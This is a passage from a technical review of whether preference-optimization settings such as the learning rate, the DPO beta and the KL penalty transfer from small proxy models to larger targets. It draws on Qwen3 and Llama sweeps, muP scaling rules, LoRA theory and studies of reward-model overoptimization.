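where $R_T$ is the gap between the target's best and worst tested scores. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. The proxy's size matters only through $x_P$, and two proxies of very different sizes can have the same $x_P$. The steepness $c_T$ and the range $R_T$ belong to the target, and they can change from one size to the next without following any trend.

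The formula also explains why transfer is asymmetric. Swapping the proxy and the target leaves the distance between their best learning rates unchanged, but the steepness and range now come from the other model. The 4B model's setting had a regret of 0.222 at 8B, while the 8B model's setting had a regret of only 0.028 at 4B. The same reasoning applies to the earlier asymmetry between 4B and 14B, where regret was 0.784 going up in size and 0.251 going down.

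Real curves can also be lopsided, which a parabola can't represent. At 4B, halving the best learning rate barely hurt performance, but doubling it reduced performance by nearly the whole range. In these experiments the best learning rate mostly fell as models grew, so a team that reused a small model's learning rate on a larger model would usually set it too high, which at 4B did more harm than setting it too low.

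A learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ probably had low regret at 8B, despite being four times that model's best rate, because the score combines two kinds of benchmark with different best settings. At 8B, the same setting ($4 \times 10^{-6}$ with a beta of 0.01) scored highest of all on the static benchmarks, while the best learning rate on the chat benchmarks was a tenth as high. At 4B, the best rate on the static benchmarks was $2 \times 10^{-6}$, so the higher rate's static results did less to offset its chat results. A team that cared only about chat quality would probably have found the transfer from 0.6B to 8B much worse than the regret of 0.287 suggests.

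Two of these figures are inconsistent. Mahadik and colleagues list the same winning setting for 8B and 14B on the shared grid, so both models' choices should have the same regret at 4B, but they report 0.028 for the 8B model's choice and 0.251 for the 14B model's. Either the two analyses scored the settings slightly differently or one of the entries is wrong. Both figures are far below 0.997, and with either one, transfer between 4B and 14B is worse going up in size. But if 0.251 is right, transfer between 4B and 8B is slightly worse going down in size than going up, and halving the best learning rate at 4B lost a quarter of the range instead of almost nothing.

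### Llama models of similar size

The team trained three Llama models on the same data with the same nine settings, then compared each model's all-benchmark score with that of the Qwen3 model nearest in size.

| Models compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | −0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | −0.40 |

In the two larger pairs, models with about the same number of parameters did best with different settings. At 8B, the best learning rate for Llama was four times that for Qwen3. The best learning rate also didn't decline with size among the Llama models, but the 8B model comes from a different release than the other two, so this isn't a clean test of the trend.

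Three pairs are too few to estimate how often two families disagree. Two unrelated orderings of nine settings will have a correlation of at least 0.7 or at most -0.7 about one time in 20, so none of the three correlations is strong evidence alone. However, another team's experience points the same way. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that, in sweeps for SFT and DPO, the OLMo 2 models needed significantly higher learning rates than the Tulu 3 recipe had used for Llama 3.1.

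The Llama results are a reason not to copy settings from a published recipe for a different model family, even at the same size. They don't contradict Chen and colleagues, who recommend a proxy from the target's own family. The Qwen3 results do challenge the use of small proxies, because the family, data and training code all stayed the same.

### How much weight the results can bear

Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with only one random seed, so their results don't show how much scores vary between repeated runs. Other teams have found this variation large enough to affect their choices. For *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), researchers swept the learning rate and beta for DPO, then trained their best setting with five seeds and kept the best run, because the Tulu 3 team had found that performance can depend on the seed. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) maps the effect of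 beta in DPO at a fixed model size and reports abrupt boundaries between good and bad results. Near those boundaries, the same beta could give results of opposite sign in different runs.

Random variation between runs tends to pull a rank correlation towards zero, so it could explain the correlation of −0.02 between 8B and 14B on the all-benchmark score. The two models may agree more than that. Random variation is a less convincing explanation for six negative correlations out of six, but those six reuse the same five rankings, so they are much weaker evidence than six independent results. The 0.6B ranking on the chat benchmarks is also doubtful, because a second judge model ordered the settings differently.

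The regret of 0.997 is more sensitive to chance than the correlations are, because it depends heavily on a single run at 4B. A run at that size took about 100 GPU-hours on average, so four more seeds for that setting would have taken about 400, a small addition to the study's total of 11,849. The winner also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When Mahadik and colleagues resampled the eleven benchmarks at random, allowing repeats, the original winner on the shared grid came first again in only 48% to 71% of the resamples, depending on model size.

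Several winners were at the edge of the grid, so the true best settings may be outside it. The winning beta of 0.01 was the lowest tested on this data. At 1.7B, the best of all ten settings used a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-6}$, the highest tested at that size. The transfer analysis excludes this setting because not every size had a run at that rate. A team tuning at 1.7B would have carried the higher rate over to larger models, and would probably have lost more performance than the analysis shows, since 4B already did so badly at half that rate. The 14B model's best learning rate, $4 \times 10^{-7}$, was also outside the shared grid. The regret of 0.784 at 14B is therefore measured from the best shared setting, not the best setting found at that size.

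Normalised regret also doesn't show the absolute loss. It could be near 1 whether the settings differed by half a point or by 20. On one benchmark, the nine shared settings can differ by at most 295 Elo points, because they all belong to the grid of 16 at 4B. The gap could be much smaller if the worst results on the larger grid came from its highest learning rate, $8 \times 10^{-6}$, which isn't one of the nine. The evidence that a bad setting can do serious damage at 4B is therefore stronger than the evidence that the setting copied from 1.7B did so.

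### Above 14B

No one seems to have published a DPO sweep that varies learning rate and beta together on a model larger than 14B. The compute required is probably one reason. The final DPO run for the 70B *Tulu 3* model took 19 hours on 64 GPUs, or 1,216 GPU-hours. A grid of nine such runs would take about 10,900 GPU-hours, more than Mahadik and colleagues used for all their DPO training across eight models and two data sets.

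*Tulu 3* reports a smaller test at 70B, which compared learning rates on two mixtures of preference data using a version of DPO that adjusts for response length. The scores are averages over the paper's development benchmarks.

| Learning rate | Earlier mixture | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.17 | 74.35 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.12 | not run |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.06 | not run |

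The final 8B recipe used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Copying that rate to 70B would have been the right choice on the earlier mixture, where it beat the next best by 1.6 points. On the final mixture it would have lost 3.2 points, and the team chose $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for the released model. This loss is in ordinary benchmark points, unlike the Qwen3 regrets. The result also shows that retuning once at the target size isn't enough, because a change of data can move the best learning rate again.

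The test produced only six scores and covered only two learning rates on the mixture that mattered most. It also started from an older checkpoint than the one used for the final model. It shows that the right learning rate at 8B can be the wrong one at 70B, but not how often that happens or whether beta also needs retuning.

The case for retuning is strongest for the learning rate. The best beta on the all-benchmark score was 0.01 at all five Qwen3 sizes, although the true best may be lower, while the best learning rate varied by a factor of four within the shared grid. Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching the two together on the target model, and they found that partial runs can reduce the compute this takes. But they tested only whether the same values carry over. If the best learning rate changes predictably with size, a team could adjust for the change in advance and would need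 far less retuning.

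## The case for rescaling the learning rate by a rule

The third position depends on a rule that predicts how the best learning rate changes with model size. Researchers have worked out such rules for pretraining, where they can save a lot of compute. Whether the rules work for preference optimization is much less clear, although the DPO runs of Mahadik and colleagues allow a partial test.

### Why wider layers need smaller steps

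The width of a model, also called its hidden size, is the number of values that each layer passes on for every token. Each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of those $n$ values:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

At the start of pretraining, the weights are random with variance $1/n$. The terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so $h$ stays at about the same size however wide the layer is.

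Training steps don't cancel in this way. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. As a result, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, whether its gradient is large or small. The gradient of $w_i$ is $x_i$ times a factor that all the unit's weights share, so weights with positive inputs move one way and weights with negative inputs move the other. On a single training example, one step therefore changes the sum by about

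$$|\Delta h| \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i| = \eta\, n\, \overline{|x|}$$

Every term pushes $h$ in the same direction, so the change grows in proportion to $n$. Suppose the inputs have an average absolute value of 0.8 and the learning rate is $4 \times 10^{-6}$. One step changes $h$ by about 0.003 in a layer of width 1,024 and by about 0.016 in a layer of width 5,120. For the change to be the same in the wider layer, the learning rate has to fall fivefold, to $8 \times 10^{-7}$. A real batch contains many examples, so the signs agree less perfectly, but any consistent agreement still makes the change grow with $n$.

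### One learning rate for many widths

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, turn this reasoning into a method called maximal update parametrization (muP), which scales the learning rate and initial weights separately for each type of layer.

| Weights | Adam learning rate as width $n$ grows | Initial variance as $n$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | constant | constant |
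| Hidden layers | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |
| Output layer | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ |

Embeddings need a different rule because the model looks up each token's embedding directly, without summing over $n$ inputs. If a team used a single learning rate for the whole model and lowered it as width grew, the embeddings of a very wide model would hardly change during training. Yang and colleagues found that a transformer of width 8,192 trained better with muP than with the standard set-up, even after they tuned the standard model's learning rate.

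With muP, a team tunes the base learning rate on a narrow model and copies it to a wide one. Yang and colleagues tested this on German-to-English translation with a 4M-parameter proxy and a 40M-parameter target. With equal compute, tuning with five trials on the target gave a median score of 35.00 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, while tuning with 64 trials on the proxy gave 35.33. Copying the proxy's settings without muP made training diverge.

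In its largest test, "Tensor Programs V" used muP to transfer settings from a 40M-parameter proxy to a 6.7B-parameter version of GPT-3. The search for those settings took 7% of the compute used to pretrain the large model. That model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. The comparison isn't clean, because the rerun used a different form of attention by mistake and the muP model trained at higher numerical precision to avoid divergence.

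Support for muP in transformers is mainly experimental. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits a 2026 paper by Hayou with the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across width, and that proof covers only linear networks.

A stable best learning rate also doesn't guarantee a good model. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) tested muP on models of users' actions at four sizes. The best rate varied across sizes by a factor of two with muP and a factor of five with the default set-up. But the default set-up had the lower training loss at every size, by at least 0.68 nats, a large gap.

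### Batch size and training length

Width is only one of the things that change between a small trial and a production run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues extend muP to depth, batch size and training length. In their rule, the learning rate for hidden weights is

$$\eta_{\text{target}} = \eta_{\text{proxy}} \cdot \frac{1}{m_N} \cdot m_L^{\alpha - 1} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{m_B}{m_D}}$$

Each $m$ is a ratio of target to proxy: $m_N$ for width, $m_L$ for number of layers, $m_B$ for batch size and $m_D$ for amount of training data. The exponent $\alpha$, between 0.5 and 1, sets how strongly the model shrinks each layer's contribution as the number of layers grows. At $\alpha = 1$, depth has no effect on the learning rate.

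Training length matters because teams often shorten their trials to save compute. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate for a short pretraining run must be adjusted for a long one. With the batch size fixed, the best rate fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of updates, so a run four times as long needed about half the rate.

Their explanation treats training as a noisy motion through the space of possible weights. In this picture, $k$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ cover an amount of time proportional to $k\eta^2$, so four times as many steps cover the same time if $\eta$ is half as large. When the team instead used more data by making each batch larger, the number of updates didn't change, and the best learning rate stayed almost the same, as the rule predicts.

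Other researchers have found different exponents. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses a cube-root rule, under which a run four times as long needs a rate about 37% lower instead of 50%. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also cite earlier work with exponents from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on model size. For a run ten times as long, those exponents divide the rate by two to five.

Weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights during training, can also matter. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that muP's transfer works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust the weight decay. Mahadik and colleagues used no weight decay in their DPO runs, so this problem doesn't affect them.

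### Testing the rule on DPO

Mahadik and colleagues kept the data and batch size the same for every Qwen3 model, so under the rule only width and depth change the learning rate. The hidden size grows from 1,024 in the 0.6B model to 5,120 in the 14B model, which means the rate should fall to a fifth of its value. Going from 28 layers to 40 would lower it by at most another 16%.

The table compares a $1/n$ prediction from the best all-benchmark rate at 0.6B with the best rates among all settings the team tested at each size. Rates are in units of $10^{-6}$, and an asterisk marks a rate at the edge of the tested range.

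| Qwen3 model | Hidden size | Predicted | Best on all benchmarks | Best on chat | Best on static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1,024 | 4 | 4 | 8* | 4 |
| 1.7B | 2,048 | 2 | 8* | 4 | 8* |
| 4B | 2,560 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.4* | 2 |
| 8B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 0.4* | 4* |
| 14B | 5,120 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4* |

Between the smallest and largest models, the best learning rate fell tenfold on all benchmarks together and twentyfold on the chat benchmarks, but was the same at both sizes on the static ones. A single rule based on width can't fit all three results. At 14B, the best rate differed by a factor of ten between the chat and static benchmarks, twice the change that the rule predicts across the whole range of sizes.

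On the all-benchmark score, the rule does well if the proxy is the 0.6B model. It predicts 2 × 10⁻⁶ for 4B and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for both 8B and 14B, after rounding to the nearest of the three rates tested at every size. Each prediction was the best of the three rates at its size, so the rule would have had zero regret, whereas copying the rate unchanged did almost as badly as possible at 4B.

The rule mostly fails with the 1.7B model as the proxy. That model's best shared rate was also $4 \times 10^{-6}$, but it is twice as wide as the 0.6B model, so the rule lowers the rate by only half the factor for any larger target. For the 4B model it gives $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$, which rounds to $4 \times 10^{-6}$ and so avoids none of the loss. At 8B and 14B it rounds to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, with regrets of 0.222 and 0.784. A team that tuned on only one of these proxies could not have known whether the rule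 would help.

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of model width and the learning rate that did best across all benchmarks gives an exponent of about −1.5, steeper than the rule's −1. But with only five points, a rough 95% interval runs from −3.5 to 0.5, so the data are also compatible with no relationship. Mahadik and colleagues fit their own trend using the chat score, but they use it only to describe these five models and warn against predicting other sizes from it.

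The chat results are the best evidence for a real decline, because the Llama models show one too. Their best learning rate for chat fell from $4 \times 10^{-6}$ at 1B to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ at 3B and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ at 8B. On the static benchmarks, the best rate rose from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ at 1B to $4 \times 10^{-6}$ at 3B and stayed there at 8B. The hidden size only doubles from 1B to 8B, so in both families the best chat rate fell faster than $1/n$. The Llama chat rates at 1B and 8B were at opposite edges of the grid, so the true fall could be larger.

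Benchmark scores may be an unfair test of a rule that Yang and colleagues developed for training loss. Mahadik and colleagues also ran an earlier search that chose the learning rate and beta by the DPO loss on held-out pairs, with 20 trials at each size and no fixed grid. The chosen rate fell 4.2-fold, from $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ at 0.6B to $4.4 \times 10^{-6}$ at 14B, which is close to the predicted fivefold fall. But at 1.7B the rate was 2.6 times as high as at 0.6B, when under the rule it should have halved. The same rise appears in the all-benchmark results, so it may not be an accident of one search. The DPO loss is also a poor guide to benchmark scores, so a learning rate that gave the lowest loss wouldn't necessarily produce the best model.

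Their runs on UltraFeedback give a rough test of the length rule. Training on this smaller data set took less than a quarter as many updates, so under the square-root rule the best rate should be 2.1 times as high. At 4B, this raises the predicted rate from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4.2 \times 10^{-6}$, close to the $4 \times 10^{-6}$ that performed best. At 8B and 14B, it raises the predicted rate from $1 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2.1 \times 10^{-6}$, but $4 \times 10^{-6}$ again performed best. The shorter run can therefore explain only part of the change at the larger sizes. The rest probably comes from the preference data itself, which the rule doesn't account for. Because $4 \times 10^{-6}$ performed best at every size and was the highest rate tested, the UltraFeedback results can't show whether the best rate falls as models grow.

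### What published learning rates show

Published recipes differ in whether they change the learning rate with model size at all.

| Recipe | Model size | Algorithm | Learning rate | How it relates to size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SmolTulu* | 1.7B | DPO | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | changed from the 8B *Tulu 3* recipe |
| *Tulu 3* | 8B | DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | rate for the 8B model |
| *Tulu 3* | 70B | DPO | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | chosen after tests at 70B |
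| Tan and colleagues | 0.5B to 72B | GRPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | same at every size |

Only the *Tulu 3* models allow a direct check of the rule, since the 8B and 70B models both come from Llama 3.1 and the team tested more than one rate at 70B. The hidden size doubles from 4,096 at 8B to 8,192 at 70B, so the rule lowers the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, close to the $2 \times 10^{-7}$ the team chose. But on the team's earlier data mixture, for which the rule gives the same rate, the higher rate had done better at 70B, so lowering it by the rule would probably have made that model worse.

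Differences in batch size can hide how far apart two recipes' learning rates are. The *SmolTulu* rate is only 1.6 times the 8B *Tulu 3* rate, but the smaller model also trained on batches of 12 pairs instead of 128. By the square-root rule, its rate of $8 \times 10^{-7}$ corresponds to $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$ at *Tulu 3*'s batch size. That is about five times the 8B rate, whereas the width rule predicts a factor of only two because the smaller model is half as wide.

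General advice is often too broad to help with this choice. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, recommends learning rates between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ without mentioning model size. That is a tenfold range, and the best learning rate across all benchmarks falls by the same factor from 0.6B to 14B.

### Why fine-tuning may not follow the pretraining rule

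Part of the argument for $1/n$ applies to a pretrained model. A step's effect on a layer grows with width because the update aligns with the inputs, and that alignment doesn't require random weights. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) derives the same $1/n$ rule for fine-tuning a linear layer that starts from pretrained weights. The paper simplifies the problem by training one layer on one example for a fixed number of steps, with a version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient.

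But the rule only sets learning rates so that two models change by the same amount, which may not be best for both. In pretraining, every model starts from random weights and has to learn nearly everything. DPO starts from a model that already answers reasonably well, so the best amount of change may depend on how far its answers are from the preferred ones. If larger models need less change, their best rate would fall faster than $1/n$, as the chat results suggest. This is only a guess, since Mahadik and colleagues didn't measure how much each model's layers changed.

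Models in a family also differ in more than width. Developers fix the initial weights and the scaling of each layer before preference optimization begins, so a team can't apply all of muP afterwards. It could still give each type of layer its own learning rate, but Mahadik and colleagues used one rate for the whole model, as is usual in fine-tuning. A rate that suits the hidden layers of a wide model may then be too low for its embeddings, and the best single rate is a compromise between the two.

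Short runs are another problem. Yang and colleagues found that settings generally transferred in language modelling if training lasted at least about 5,000 steps and width, depth and batch size also met minimum values. Mahadik and colleagues' DPO runs lasted about 2,000 steps at most. Yang and colleagues also warn that muP may not be enough for fine-tuning on small data sets, where overfitting can limit performance. Settings that control overfitting depend on the amount of data and the size of the model, and muP doesn't rescale them. Beta is probably one of these settings, because it limits how far the policy moves to fit the preference pairs.

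### A separate rule for LoRA

Many teams use LoRA for trials because it needs less memory than full fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each pretrained weight matrix $W^*$ unchanged and adds the product of two small trainable matrices:

$$W = W^* + a\,BA$$

$B$ has $n$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $a$ is a fixed multiplier. The rank $r$ is usually far smaller than $n$.

A learning rate that suits full fine-tuning is usually much too low for LoRA. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* recommends a rate about ten times as high. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found the same ratio in a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, with best rates of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for LoRA and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for full fine-tuning. LoRA was also more sensitive to the choice of rate. At four times its best rate, LoRA lost 3.4 points of accuracy, while full fine-tuning lost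 0.2.

Sources disagree on whether the ratio stays at ten as models grow. The blog post *LoRA Training Dynamics* describes it as independent of hidden size, but another version of the *LoRA Primer* gives a range of 20 to 100, depending on model size.

The theory of Chen, Villar and Hayou supports a ratio that grows. LoRA usually starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$. After a few steps, the entries of $B$ have size about $\eta$, and the updates to $A$ have changed each of its $r$ outputs by about $\eta n$. Multiplying these through the layer gives a change of about

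$$a \cdot r \cdot \eta \cdot \eta n = a\, r\, n\, \eta^2$$

To keep this constant, $\eta$ must be proportional to $1/\sqrt{a\,r\,n}$. With the common choice $a = 1/r$, the rank cancels and the rate falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* likewise explains that the $1/r$ factor makes the best rate roughly independent of rank.

Between hidden sizes of 1,024 and 5,120, the LoRA rate should then fall by a factor of 2.2, and the rate for full fine-tuning by a factor of five. If the LoRA rate is ten times the full fine-tuning rate for the smaller model, it should be about 22 times that rate for the larger one. A team that tuned with LoRA at 0.6B and then did a full run at 14B would have to correct for both the method and the size, so dividing the rate by ten would not be enough.

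If the multiplier stays constant instead, the best learning rate should fall as $1/\sqrt{r}$. Results from *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) are close to this. As the rank rose from 2 to 512, the best Adam rate fell fourteenfold on maths data and tenfold on code, compared with a predicted sixteenfold.

Chen, Villar and Hayou also propose a way to avoid the conversion. If $B$ starts random, $A$ starts at zero and $a = 1$, the best LoRA rate should scale as $1/n$, as in full fine-tuning, and shouldn't depend on rank. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on *Tulu 3* data with this initialization, the best LoRA rate matched the best rate for full fine-tuning. They report reliable transfer in other tasks too, including reinforcement learning. The two rates must scale the same way with width to match, but this doesn't guarantee a match, so the evidence for an exact match comes from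 the experiments. A team could use this set-up to tune the rate with LoRA on the target model and then reuse it for full fine-tuning, without extrapolating from a smaller model.

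## Whether the KL penalty and beta keep their meaning as models grow

muP and its extensions rescale the learning rate, but they contain no rule for beta. A team that moves from a 1B proxy to a 70B target can copy the number, but the same number may let the two models move very different distances from their reference models.

### One beta, different reference models

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and that beta is 0.5. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the better answer by $e^{1/0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.39$, whatever those odds were. If the reference model gives the better answer a probability of $q$, the best policy gives it

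$$p = \frac{q\,e^{2}}{q\,e^{2} + (1 - q)}$$

The denominator is the normaliser $Z$. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes $Z$ with a beta subscript because $Z$ depends on both beta and the reference model. The table shows the result for three reference models, with KL in nats (natural-log units).

| Reference probability of the better answer | Best policy's probability | KL |
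|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.08 |
| 30% | 76% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 0.06 |

With the same beta and rewards, the model that starts out giving the better answer 30% of the time changes its behaviour greatly, while the one that starts at 1% still gives the worse answer 93% of the time. A model that starts at 90% has little left to gain, so its KL is small too. If larger models start out giving the better answer more often, their KL at a given beta could therefore rise or fall with size.

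The 1% model would need a beta of about 0.31 to have the same KL as the 30% model, 0.45 nats, and would then give the better answer 21% of the time. To reach 76%, it would need a beta of 0.17, and its KL would be 2.95 nats. A team can usually match only one of beta, KL and behaviour between two models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes much of the research on this kind of training as a study of how to use a "KL budget", the distance a policy may move from its starting point. That budget might carry over between model sizes even if beta has to change.

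### Why a run may end before it reaches the optimum

The figures above are for the best policy at a given beta, and a real training run may never reach it. In DPO, each pair's effect on the update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is how much training has widened the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. At the start $\Delta$ is zero, so the factor is 0.5 for every beta. Once $\Delta$ reaches 20 nats, the factor is 0.12 at a beta of 0.1 but still 0.45 at a beta of 0.01.

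At the higher beta, the pair has lost most of its influence, so the loss limits how far the policy moves. At the lower beta, the pair keeps nearly all its initial influence, so how far the policy moves depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of updates. Beta also scales the gradient, but Adam cancels most of that effect.

This is why beta and the learning rate trade off. When beta is low, halving it again barely changes how far the trained model moves from the reference model, while halving the learning rate shortens that distance considerably. When beta is high, a lower learning rate mainly delays the point at which the loss levels off. A team that copies beta from its small proxy model but lowers the learning rate for a larger one may move from the second case to the first.

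*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example of two methods that share a theoretical optimum but end in different places. One method keeps beta fixed and replaces the reference model with the current policy after each round of training. If every round converges, each one contributes another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the policy after round $i$ is

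$$\pi_i \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, \exp(i\,r/\beta)$$

One method replaces the reference model each round. The other keeps the original reference model and lowers the KL coefficient to $\beta/i$ in round $i$. The two methods have the same optimum, so they would have produced the same policy if both had converged. In practice, lowering the coefficient did better than keeping $\beta$ fixed but not as well as replacing the reference model.

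### Coefficients and policy size in PPO

The best-known published KL coefficients come from PPO runs. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reported the best ratings at a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor ratings at both 0 and 2. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used 0.01 for its 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for its 34B and 70B models.

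Meta's team also whitened the reward scores, putting them on a standard scale, partly to balance them against the penalty. Since only the ratio of reward to beta matters, whitening makes it more likely that the larger models really had a looser constraint. But the published values don't show how the 70B model would have performed at 0.01. *Baichuan 2* (2023) used a single schedule for its 7B and 13B models, lowering the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.005 during training. *Llama 2* also used one value for those two sizes, so the two papers don't conflict.

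For controlled measurements, the main source is still Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used GPT-3 models and let a 6B "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. When a policy trained against one of the smaller reward models, its gold reward rose at first and then fell, which they call overoptimization. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

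$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = a/b - 1$.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters with no KL penalty. The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. In a separate test, they varied the penalty on the 1.2B policy and found that the gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached, so the penalty acted like stopping the run early. They didn't vary policy size and penalty together, so their results can't show whether the best coefficient changes with size.

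The results suggest copying the KL instead of beta. A team could find the KL at which quality peaks on the proxy, then stop the target's run at that KL or adjust its beta to reach it. The same beta might not bring the target to that KL, because the 6B policy had a lower KL than the 1.2B policy after the same number of steps. Neither run had a penalty, so the difference must come from how the models learn. A larger model may need a lower beta or a longer run to reach the same KL, which fits the direction of Meta's choice.

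A low KL penalty coefficient could look safe in a short trial and still allow overoptimization in the full run. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so a trial a quarter as long would reach about a sixteenth of the KL. With a penalty, KL levelled off only at the higher coefficients.

The same effect may explain an apparent conflict with the InstructGPT result. Gao and colleagues used the same training set-up but found no measurable benefit from the penalty at a given KL, whereas InstructGPT did poorly without one. Both findings can be true if the InstructGPT run continued past its peak. Gao and colleagues also warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to other hyperparameters.

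### The size of the reward model

Scaling up a recipe often means using a larger reward model as well as a larger policy. Gao and colleagues found that $b$ fell as the reward model grew, while $a$ stayed about the same, so the peak moved to a higher KL. The shift can be large because the KL at the peak depends exponentially on $a/b$. If $a/b$ were 3, the peak would be at 55 nats, and lowering $b$ by a tenth would move it to 106.

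*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that with a 13B reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as beta shrank. With a 70B reward model, training was more robust and performed better at a low beta than it did with the 13B one. A lower beta in a recipe for larger models may therefore reflect the reward model rather than the policy.

The best beta in that study also depended on the benchmark. The lowest beta gave the highest scores on AlpacaEval 2 but reduced maths scores. The AlpacaEval 2 result is probably because GPT-4 scores the responses on that benchmark and also supplied the preferences used to train the reward models.

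### DPO, IPO and SLiC on three model sizes

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for overoptimization in methods that have no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. For each loss and size they tried seven betas, all with the same learning rate. They then had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries of 256 posts with summaries from the data set.

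At the same betas, the 1B model reached much higher KL than the larger ones, performed worse and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9B model overoptimized less, and hardly at all with IPO. Runs with a low beta generally did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse, so the best beta also depended on when training stopped. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring betas may be noise.

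Policy size mattered far more in the DPO experiments than in the PPO experiments, probably because DPO uses the policy as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed when they changed the policy. The DPO results are therefore more comparable to their finding that larger reward models are less prone to overoptimization, and they agree with it.

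Small models also learned a cruder version of the preferences. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well response length alone predicted the reward implied by each trained policy. Length was a much better predictor for the 1B model than for the two larger models, and at every size it was a better predictor when the KL budget was small. When a high beta looks best on a small proxy, part of its score may therefore come from longer or shorter responses.

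These results support adjusting beta with model size, but they don't provide a formula for the best beta. The team fitted the curve from the PPO work to its win rates, with $d$ as the input. It also used one learning rate for all sizes, so part of the difference in KL could disappear if each size had its own.

Later work has added little about the effect of model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) still cites these two studies for how overoptimization changes with scale, and notes that most comparisons in the field cover two to five sizes within one model family. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that training with a KL penalty stayed stable on Pythia 6.9B with only a small KL budget, and concludes that effective budgets vary with scale. This weakens the case for copying a KL value from the proxy, although a stable run may not be at its best KL.

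### A best beta of 0.01 at every Qwen3 size

Mahadik and colleagues found that the all-benchmark winners on the Dolci data had a beta of 0.01 at all five Qwen3 sizes. This is the best available evidence that one beta can suit many sizes, but 0.01 was also the lowest value tested. If the best beta were 0.009 at 0.6B and 0.001 at 14B, the winners at both sizes would still have had a beta of 0.01.

All five models got their best overall score on that grid at a beta of 0.01 or lower. Their best betas are less consistent when the two groups of benchmarks are considered separately, and the agreement disappears when the data change.

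| Qwen3 model | Dolci, all benchmarks | Dolci, chat | Dolci, static | UltraFeedback, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1.7B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 4B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 14B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

On UltraFeedback, the best beta for the four larger models was 0.04, the highest value in that grid. The best beta therefore moved from one end of the range to the other when the data set changed, but stayed the same as model size increased from 1.7B to 14B. The Llama models were a small exception, as their best beta on Dolci rose from 0.01 at 1B and 3B to 0.02 at 8B, whereas Meta's PPO coefficients fell with model size.

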